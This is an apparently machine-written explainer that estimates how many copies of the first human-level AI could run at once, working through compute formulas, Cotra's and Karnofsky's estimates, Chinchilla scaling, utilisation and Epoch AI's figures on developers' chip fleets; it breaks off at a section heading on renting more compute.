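# How many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once

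## What counts as a copy, and how copies are counted

A human-level AI is an AI system that can do the work of a skilled person working remotely at a computer. Published estimates of how many copies of such a system could run at once on the day its developer finishes it range from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about chips and software, but much of it comes from authors using "copy" to mean different things.

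Large numbers of copies are plausible because creating a model costs far more than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop but customers can run for very little. The chips used for months to create the model can also run it afterward. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects those chips to be enough for "millions of instances".

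The number of copies sets how much work the first human-level AI could do on the day it is ready, which is why Toby Ord treats it as a key parameter for AI governance in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If the system were so expensive to run that its developer could keep only fifty copies going, they would be remarkable to study and could staff one small laboratory, but they would barely affect the wider economy. With 300 million copies, each as productive as an ordinary employee, one company would command more than twice the labour of the United States, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024 according to BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs*. Figures in between are harder to judge. A hundred thousand copies would be negligible in the world economy but would outnumber everyone now employed at the leading AI laboratories, perhaps by ten to one.

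### How one model does many jobs at once

A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, together with a recipe for multiplying and adding them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and practice problems through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model to do work, with its parameters fixed. Engineers measure the computation for both in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model.

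Models read and write text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Processing each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter used, one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token, and those they do use are called active parameters. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Each token it produces takes about 64 billion FLOP, plus an additional amount for processing the earlier text, which grows as that text gets longer.

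Arithmetic is only half of the story, because a chip must also fetch the parameters from memory before it can use them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case: one chip, short texts, all parameters active. The time per token is then whichever is longer, the fetching or the arithmetic:

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

In each step, the chip needs Np/B seconds to read the parameters from memory and 2Nb/C seconds to do the arithmetic, where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the bytes per second the chip can read from memory, C its FLOP/s, and b the number of requests it handles together. With a single request, reading takes far longer than arithmetic, and the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time. But the chip reads the parameters only once per step, however many requests it is handling, so it can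 take on more requests without slowing down until the two times are equal, at b = pC / 2B. Beyond that point, a larger batch slows every request and doesn't increase total output. In this simple case, the ideal batch size depends on the chip and on how compactly the developer stores the parameters, but not on the size of the model, because N cancels out.

In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 occupies about 500 gigabytes in compact form, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read it in just under a thousandth of a second. If each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the rack's total output rises with the number of users up to about 870. With 25,000 input tokens, that limit falls to 130. These figures are theoretical and exclude communication and software losses, but they show why hundreds of jobs can run from one set of stored parameters.

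Each job needs its own working memory of the text so far. In the 8,000-token case, this takes roughly 280 megabytes, about 1/1,800 of the space the shared parameters take. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to the common assumption that anyone can clone an AI an arbitrary number of times, since a large model needs dozens of chips just to store its parameters. He is right about the first copy on each group of chips. The next few hundred copies usually need only a small working memory each, and then the operator needs another group of chips.

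In these estimates, a copy is one running stream of a model's work, though the word could refer to other things. The philosopher David Chalmers has raised a similar question about what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the four candidates Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that serves it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a thread, meaning one continuing conversation. In his abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers favours virtual entities tied to threads. His reasons concern minds, but the choice also suits a count of labour, because a thread carries a task from beginning to end. Counting models would give a total of one, and counting racks would only describe the data centres.

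### Copies, copy-years and workers

A copy-year is one copy running for one year. Copy-years measure total running time, so they don't determine how many copies run at once. A million copy-years could be a million copies running for one year or a hundred thousand running for ten.

Total agent work also differs from the number of agents running at once in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the company's heaviest internal users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That requires at least three agents running at once at some point, but it could also have been sixty agents running for a single hour. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each is also a total, based on using as much compute to run the model as was used to train it. How many of those copies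 could run at once depends on how fast the developer's chips can do that much computation.

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time person, on tasks the AI can do. This differs from a copy because copies need not work at human speed. Amodei supposes that each of his millions of instances takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If output rose in proportion to speed, one million copies would equal 10 million to 100 million workers. He adds that the system may have to wait for the physical world or for other software, which would lower the figure. A copy may even amount to less than one worker if it writes quickly but needs pages of deliberation for every small decision.

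### The general formula

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the calculation in its barest form: available computing power divided by the computing power that one AI needs. Written out in full, it is:

human-equivalent workers = (FLOP/s available × share used for running copies × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens needed per second of human work)

The top line is the number of arithmetic operations used to run copies each second, and the bottom line is the number needed to replace one person at work for a second. The values in the right-hand column are invented round numbers.

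| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s available | Rated speed of all the chips the developer can use | 10²¹ |
| Share used for running copies | The part of those chips not busy with training or experiments | 50% |
| Utilisation | The share of a chip's rated computing power that the work actually uses | 20% |
| FLOP per token | About twice the number of active parameters (here 500 billion) | 10¹² |
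| Tokens needed per second of human work | Tokens the system must produce to get done what a person does in one second | 10 |

The top line comes to 10²¹ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dividing by 10¹² FLOP per token gives 100 million tokens per second, and dividing that by 10 gives 10 million human-equivalent workers.

Calculating the number of simultaneous copies also requires an assumption about the speed of each stream. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second, a total of 100 million tokens per second is enough for 2 million copies, each doing the work of five people. Over six months, they add up to 1 million copy-years. A paper could therefore use 10 million human equivalents, 2 million copies or 1 million copy-years as its headline figure for the same chips running the same model.

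The formula gives the number of people whose work the system matches at a given moment. Machines can run 24 hours a day, the length of three eight-hour shifts, so an estimate that compares a full day of machine output with one person's working day is three times higher, at 30 million.

Test-time reasoning, the extra computation a model uses while doing a task, raises the last factor. Suppose the system reaches human quality only by thinking at length and checking itself, and this multiplies the tokens per task by 20. This reasoning multiplier raises the last factor from 10 to 200 and reduces the 10 million workers to 500,000. If the extra tokens all go into longer chains of thought, there are still 2 million streams, but each does a quarter of one person's work. Ord makes the same point with a multiplier of 100, which means the developer can take on 1% as many tasks.

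Barak's early figures show how much this factor alone can change a count. He estimated that matching only the words a person speaks takes about 10,000 tokens an hour, or 3 per second. Allowing for unspoken thought, and for making several attempts and keeping the best, raised his estimate to between 100,000 and 1 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the same hardware supports only a tenth to a hundredth as many workers.

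The other factors are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which arrives at a median of 7 million, assumes that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power goes to running models, that utilisation is between 5% and 30%, and that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. Utilisation is low largely because chips that produce text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. The ranges for utilisation and active parameters each span a factor of six, so together they put a factor of 36 between the lowest and highest answers. The number of tokens needed for one second of human work is probably the least certain of the five factors. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "poorly measured", and a tenfold error in it would change the result tenfold.

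### Human-level at which tasks

Writers differ on how capable the AI must be. Karnofsky means a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Barak requires it to match an above-average worker in many industries, considering only remote jobs. Amodei's standard is higher than either. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so each of his millions of instances would be more capable than an ordinary employee.

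Even with an agreed definition, an actual system is unlikely to meet it equally well on every task. Ord points out that AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and he suggests asking, for each job, whether a system will cost more or less than the wage when it can first do that job better than a person. This fits the formula, because the tokens needed per second of human work differ from task to task. Epoch AI observe that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Other tasks remain beyond current systems however much computation they use. With the invented numbers above, a task that needs 1 token per second of human work gives 100 million workers, one that needs 100 gives 1 million, and one the system cannot do gives zero.

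This is why Epoch AI warns against reading its figure of 7 million as 7 million jobs. Suppose a system can do nine tenths of the work in an occupation, but the remaining tenth is indispensable and needs a person. A person who does just that tenth can complete ten jobs. If 10,000 such people are available, they and the machines can fill only 100,000 positions, even if the formula gives 10 million workers.

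## From training compute to a number of copies

Karnofsky's 2022 estimate needs only one division. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the amount of computation used to create the model could also run about 317 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million, which he notes would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

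The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. A cluster (a large group of chips working on one job) that performs 10³⁰ FLOP in a year can run 317 million copies at once. A cluster that does it in 100 days is 3.65 times as fast and can run 1.16 billion. Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, put the combined speed of the world's AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the year-long run would need eight times that. Karnofsky sets his example around 2036, so he is assuming that many more chips will be built by then.

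### Where the two inputs come from

Karnofsky took both numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" (TAI stands for transformative AI). According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky treats this target and a skilled remote worker as one, though they aren't quite the same. Since nobody had built a transformative model, Cotra took the human brain as her reference point.

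Her unit for the compute needed to run a model is FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. If a model uses a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, it uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain. The unit therefore measures the compute needed to run one copy at human pace, however fast the model actually runs.

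Cotra puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She then multiplies by ten to allow for how crude the neural networks of 2020 seemed beside it, which gives a centre of about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for the model. From this she works out a size. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects between 0.1 and 10 such passes a second to be enough for human pace. Her central guess is about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A larger model needs more training data, and the training cost follows:

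training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra calls the second factor the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second or so is enough for predicting the next word, but the ability to master complicated new skills might require years. This was her largest source of uncertainty, and she split it into three hypotheses with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year. Three more hypotheses tie the training compute to the human genome, to the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, and to all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution.

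The weights in the table below come from Epoch AI's guide, and the median training compute figures come from Cotra. The last column is each median divided by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, converted to years.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median training FLOP | Copy-years from the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 32,000 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 32 million |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 10 billion |
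| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 95 billion |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 320 trillion |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 320,000 trillion |

Dividing one median by another is crude, and Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so better algorithms would lower every figure in the column. She gives the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Still, the copy-years range over thirteen orders of magnitude while the compute needed to run a copy stays fixed, so the disagreement is almost entirely about training compute.

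Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is near the low end of the range for training compute. He describes it as about the 30th percentile for the short-horizon hypothesis, and as ten times the report's projection of the computation available in 2036. He deliberately chose an early arrival date and says that the report's central estimates would strengthen his point. The table supports this for training compute.

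His running cost is harder to reconcile with the report. He describes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as about a tenth of the central estimate. But in the part of the report that covers training requirements, Cotra centres her distribution on 10¹⁶, which makes his figure a hundredth. He may have compared it with her estimate for the brain, since 10¹⁴ is a tenth of that. With 10¹⁶ the calculation becomes:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s = 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3.2 million copy-years

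Correcting that one input cuts the estimate a hundredfold, to 3 million copy-years, but this assumes that training compute stays the same. In Cotra's formula, the compute needed to run a model is one of the factors in the compute needed to train it, so a model that takes a hundred times more compute to run takes at least a hundred times more to train. If both rise by the same factor, the increase cancels out, and the number of copy-years equals the years of experience that went into training. A model trained on 300 million subjective years of data can run for 300 million years on the same compute. Holding training compute at 10³⁰ while raising running compute to 10¹⁶ assumes that 3 million subjective years of training are enough. That is optimistic on Cotra's numbers, since even her short-horizon median implies 32 million.

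### The brain as a guide to running costs

These estimates rest on a figure for the brain's computing power from Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, who summarises his findings in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. His main method counts the signals that cross synapses each second. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he expects learning and the brain's other signalling to fit within the same range.

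A second method scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and its result depends heavily on how one models the retina. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his main estimate is too low. Overall, he thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%.

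By "enough" he means an amount that would suffice, which may be more than the minimum. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks suffice for a bridge, but somebody may know how to build one with fewer. He also assumes the right software, which might be very hard to write. The first human-level AI will run on whatever software its developer has at the time, which could need much less computation than the brain or much more.

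The same numbers can also support a far lower estimate of the compute needed to run an AI. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's count, reduces the number of signals to at most 10¹⁴ a second and allows one FLOP for each. He calls the result, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, "a very conservative upper bound", and it happens to match Karnofsky's figure. Byrnes would cut it further, perhaps by a factor of 100 that he admits he doesn't justify, because simulating neurons is an inefficient way to reproduce what they achieve. A laptop, for example, takes thousands of times longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would be enough to run an AI on the level of the mathematician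 John von Neumann at human speed.

At the other end, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks this at least 3,000 times too high. With the training budget held at Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP, these views give:

| Running cost of one copy, FLOP/s | Who proposes it | Copy-years from 10³⁰ FLOP |
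|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Byrnes, after his further cut | 32 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | Karnofsky; upper bound for Byrnes | 320 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 32 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Cotra, centre for a transformative model | 3.2 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus forecasters | 110,000 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 32 |

The Byrnes and Metaculus rows are less reliable guides to the first day than the others, because Byrnes describes an AI after about three years of work on its efficiency and the Metaculus forecast allows five. An early version would probably need more compute to run than either estimate assumes for the later one.

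Byrnes also points out that a person takes about twenty years to grow from a newborn into a competent engineer, so training a human takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work. This undermines the top row, because if an AI learned that efficiently, the computation that created it would run only 20 copies for a year, however little computation each copy needed. Karnofsky's ratio is several hundred million, roughly ten million times larger. The difference comes from how much more data current methods need than a child does, and Byrnes has no good explanation for it. He mentions the suggestion that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, which evolution never had the chance to arrange, but he doubts that this is most of the explanation. Whatever the reason, large numbers of copies are a by-product of inefficient learning. A developer that could train a model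 as efficiently as a child learns would need very little computation to create it, and the number of copies would depend on how many other chips the developer could get.

Existing language models provide a rough check on the brain-based figures. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating one stream of text at 8 tokens (about 6 words) a second, slightly faster than most people read, takes 0.8 to 4.8 trillion FLOP/s. That is 2,000 to 12,500 times less than Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. GPT-5 could not do the whole of a remote worker's job, and a successor that can might be larger or need many more tokens for each task. But the gap is so wide that 10¹⁶ looks high for a system similar to today's models.

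### If the training used up the budget

All of these totals assume that the developer can use as much computation to run the model as it used to train it. A reader of Karnofsky's post asked why this would be true. If the developer owns a supercomputer, it can use the machine to run copies after training ends, at little extra cost. If it rents servers by the hour, it has to pay again, and training may have used up the whole budget. Another reader noted that a developer that spends 99% of its money on training can afford only about a hundredth as much computation for running the model. That would reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years to 3 million.

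Karnofsky accepted that training the first transformative model might use up all its developer's resources, but he gave two reasons to think the shortage would be brief. The developer raised the money for training before anyone knew whether the model would work, so once it does, investors will probably put up at least as much again. Computation also keeps getting cheaper, so before long somebody will be able to afford twice as much as the training used.

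Neither reason shows that the developer could run hundreds of millions of copies on the day it finishes training. The first is convincing, since few investments would be easier to sell than a working human-level AI, but raising money and renting chips takes time. What Karnofsky's second reason describes might take years. To run that many copies immediately, the developer would need to already own the chips or have a lease that continues after training.

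Figures on how the industry divides its computing power suggest that a developer will usually have chips outside its training cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that most AI computing power goes to running models rather than training them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses an estimate that training took about 40% in 2024, with the rest going to running models and other uses. On that split, a developer's other chips would have one and a half times the computing power of its training cluster. Public estimates vary widely, however, and the same paper cites an Epoch AI model that puts training's share at 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028. At 90%, the other chips would have only a ninth of the training cluster's computing power.

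These shares cover everything the industry trains over a year, so they don't show how much of one company's budget a single record-breaking run would take. The chips outside the training cluster are also already serving paying customers or running experiments, and the developer would have to take them off that work. The objection is stronger for a small company that spends everything it has on one rented run than for a large one with its own data centres.

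### The same calculation for a language model

For a language model, nobody has to guess what the brain does. Each token that passes through the model costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. During training there is a second step, the backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about twice as much as the first. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

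training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

running FLOP per token = 2 × parameters

The speed of the cluster, in FLOP/s, is the training FLOP divided by the time the training took. To find how many tokens a second the same cluster can process when it runs the finished model, divide that speed by the cost of a token:

tokens per second = (6 × parameters × training tokens ÷ training time) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time

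The number of parameters appears above and below the line and cancels. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. During training, the cluster gets through 1.74 million tokens a second. Without the backward pass, each one costs a third as much, so the cluster can process three times as many:

3 × 15 trillion ÷ 8.64 million = 5.2 million tokens per second

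At 8 tokens a second per stream, this is enough to run about 650,000 copies at once. If they ran for another 100 days, they would add up to 178,000 copy-years.

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because the cluster has to grow with the model. Training a model ten times as large on the same 15 trillion tokens in the same 100 days takes ten times as many chips, and those chips can then run the larger model as fast as the smaller cluster ran the smaller one. Estimating the number of copies therefore requires predicting how much data the first human-level AI will be trained on and how long training will take, but not how large it will be. For a system that doesn't exist yet, data and training time are hardly easier to predict than size.

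This version and Cotra's use different units, but in both, a model that needs a huge amount of experience to become capable leaves its developer able to run a huge number of copies.

### Finnveden's floor

To get from a size of cluster to an amount of data, Finnveden adds a rule about how much data goes with each parameter. The AI company DeepMind found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that a developer gets the most capable model for a given training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, the data grows with the model and size matters again:

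tokens per second = 60 × parameters ÷ training time

The hardware used to train a model with 10¹⁴ parameters over a year could run that model at a total of about 200 million tokens per second. For a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, the total would be about 2 billion. Finnveden also allows for long horizons like Cotra's, which would multiply these numbers further.

His headline figure is a rough lower bound on what the whole world could run. He assumes that people would want to use at least a quarter of the world's AI chips, or 10²¹ FLOP/s, for human-level AI once it existed. The largest model that anyone could train on those chips in a year would, by his estimate, produce about 23 million tokens per second when run on the same chips. A smaller model needs less compute per token, so the same chips would produce more. A larger model would need more chips to train, but those chips could also run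 it, and by the formula above they would produce more than 23 million tokens per second. At 50 tokens a second per stream, a pace he thinks well-optimised future models might reach, 23 million tokens per second is about 500,000 streams.

The plain formula gives about 31 million tokens per second, well above his 23 million. A year at 10²¹ FLOP/s is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, rounding the year to 30 million seconds as he does. With 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, training a model takes 120 × parameters² FLOP, so the largest model this compute can train has 1.6 × 10¹³ parameters. Running that model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives the 31 million tokens per second at the same 10²¹ FLOP/s.

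The difference comes from an allowance for wasted chip time. Finnveden assumes that the chips achieve only half their rated speed, and he builds this in by charging 4 FLOP per parameter instead of 2. Training then costs 240 × parameters², the largest affordable model shrinks to 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters, and:

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) = about 23 million tokens per second

Halving the efficiency reduces the number of tokens by only about 30%, because the less efficient cluster can't train as large a model, and the smaller model takes less compute to run. The last line of his published calculation uses a model size of 1.6 × 10¹³, which would give 16 million. That size assumes 2 FLOP per parameter, so it is probably left over from an earlier draft. His answer of 23 million is correct for his stated assumptions.

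Finnveden's model would have trained on about 220 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as in the example above. He has some doubts about the figure of 500,000 streams, because many of the world's chips lack the memory to run such a large model and a quarter of the total is probably too much to expect. But training needs specialised hardware more than running does, so some chips that were useless for training could still run copies. The lower bound also assumes that developers keep following the Chinchilla rule and that models don't come to need much less data. It applies to the whole world, so a single developer with a twentieth of those chips could run only a fraction of the streams.

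The Chinchilla rule also makes it possible to redo Karnofsky's estimate without reference to the brain. A model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would have 9 × 10¹³ parameters and 1.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens of training data. The same amount of computation would then run it for 5.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 8 tokens a second, that is enough to run 22 million copies for a year, with each copy needing about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The result is between Karnofsky's 300 million and the 3 million that follows from Cotra's figure for the compute needed to run each copy. It assumes over a hundred times as much training data as the 15-trillion-token example, and that much useful data may not exist.

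### How well the formula fits current practice

The derivation assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token, trains once on a large body of text, and runs as efficiently as it trained. Developers have moved away from all three assumptions, but some of the changes don't affect the number of copies.

The cancellation also holds for a mixture of experts, a model like Kimi K2.6 that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The active parameters determine the compute needed per token both in training and in use. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so counting all of them on one side and only the active ones on the other would make the answer wrong by a factor of 31. Erdil's ideal batch size, at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, is larger, however. If the requests in a large batch together use all the experts, the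 chips must read all 1 trillion parameters at each step but do arithmetic with only 32 billion per token. Keeping the arithmetic units busy then takes about 31 times as many requests as it would if every token used all the parameters. A developer running hundreds of thousands of copies will have enough requests, although each one needs working memory.

Developers also train models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve to customers. This raises the number of copies that can run at once. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active for simplicity, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens in 100 days would use about 470 tokens per parameter, against Chinchilla's 20. A developer following the Chinchilla rule with the same computation would have trained a model of 155 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion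 tokens. The same cluster could run that larger model at only 1.1 million tokens per second, compared with 5.2 million for the smaller one. However, the smaller model is less capable than the larger one would have been, so reaching human level this way takes more training compute.

A comment under Finnveden's post quotes an Epoch AI finding that where a developer can trade training costs against running costs, it does best to spend about the same on each. This also bears on the budget objection, because such a developer would have planned from the start to spend about as much on running its model as on training it, though over the model's whole working life rather than on the first day.

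Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts, now makes up a large part of some training runs. Here the model has to write its own training data. Each token costs 2 FLOP per parameter to write and about 6 more to learn from, if the developer uses it at all. The number of parameters cancels as before, and the formula becomes:

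tokens per second = (3 × ordinary training tokens + 4 × tokens written and learned from) ÷ total training time

Suppose the developer in the example adds 5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning on the same cluster. At the same efficiency, this takes another 44 days. The total grows from 178,000 copy-years to 257,000, but the cluster still processes only 5.2 million tokens per second because it has the same chips. A large reinforcement-learning run can therefore greatly increase an estimate in copy-years without increasing the number of copies that can run at once. The run also gives the developer a better estimate of the rate of text generation than any formula, because the cluster spends much of the run generating text with a nearly finished model, and an engineer can read the rate from the logs.

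The main reasons to lower the estimate concern how copies run after training. The formula assumes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, however much text came before it, but a copy in the middle of a long job has to consult everything it has read and written so far. In 2025 comments on AI hardware, Nesov estimated that a request to one of that year's reasoning models meant writing around 50,000 tokens while keeping about 100,000 in working memory. In the Kimi example, 8,000 tokens took up 280 megabytes, so 100,000 would take about 3.5 gigabytes if the memory grows in proportion. The shared parameters take up 500 gigabytes. With 143 such requests running together, the chips spend as much time reading the separate working memories as reading the parameters, and each further request reduces the average time per request by less.

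Nesov adds that the problem was worse on older hardware. Nvidia's previous generation connected only eight chips closely enough for them to work as one, which was too few for the largest models with long texts. The newer racks connect 72, and he doesn't expect the limit to return. How much long contexts reduce the number of copies therefore depends on which chips the developer owns.

Utilisation probably does the most damage to the formula. Training avoids most of the waiting for memory that slows a model as it writes, because the chips can process great blocks of text at once. Finnveden assumes 50% for both. Epoch AI's range for running models is 5% to 30%. With training at 50% and running at 5–30%, the cluster delivers only between a tenth and three fifths of what the formula promises:

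| | Plain formula | At 5% utilisation | At 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, tokens per second | 5.2 million | 0.5 million | 3.1 million |
| Streams at 8 tokens per second | 650,000 | 65,000 | 390,000 |
| Finnveden's floor, tokens per second | 23 million | 2.2 million | 13 million |
| Streams at 50 tokens per second | 500,000 | 45,000 | 270,000 |

A separate full discount for long contexts on top of this would count some of the same loss twice, because waiting for working memory is one reason utilisation is low. The range is also for copies that are mainly writing. Copies that spend most of their time reading documents or code lose far less, because they can process the whole text in parallel, much as in training.

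Developers can recover part of the loss. Finnveden notes that a finished model can run with less precise numbers than a model in training, and that developers can train a smaller model to imitate the large one. Storing each parameter in half as many bytes halves the time it takes to read them all, so a cluster that spends most of its time reading parameters could generate nearly twice as many tokens per second.

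## How much computing power could be used to run copies

The estimates so far are for copies running on the cluster that trained the model. Training requires thousands of connected chips because they must constantly exchange results, but a copy needs only the rack that holds the model's parameters. A developer can therefore run copies in every data centre it uses, including on chips not used for training, and on any other chips it can rent. The upper limit is the world's stock of AI chips.

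Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s.

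Comparing fleets requires a fixed cost per copy. With the invented values from the general formula, a copy writes 50 tokens a second at 10¹² FLOP each, which is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of useful arithmetic. At 20% utilisation, it ties up five times that much rated speed:

1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁴) = about 8 copies per H100e

If each copy needs ten times as much computing power to run, every count below falls to a tenth of its value, but the ratios between fleets stay the same.

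### The developer's whole fleet

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the latest estimates, for December 2025. They cover all the chips each developer uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns them. The last column shows how many copies those chips could run at eight copies per H100e.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Copies if every chip ran them |
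|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 14 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 13 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 9.5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 8 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.9 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It gave the figures as electrical power, with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

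Google and Meta own many more chips than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of 3.4 million Nvidia H100 chips running, of which DeepMind used a little under half. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products. If DeepMind finished a human-level AI, Google could in principle double DeepMind's computing power by reassigning those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that could reassign chips to them.

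These fleets are also growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests another fourfold rise. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, enough for 56 million copies.

### Renting more

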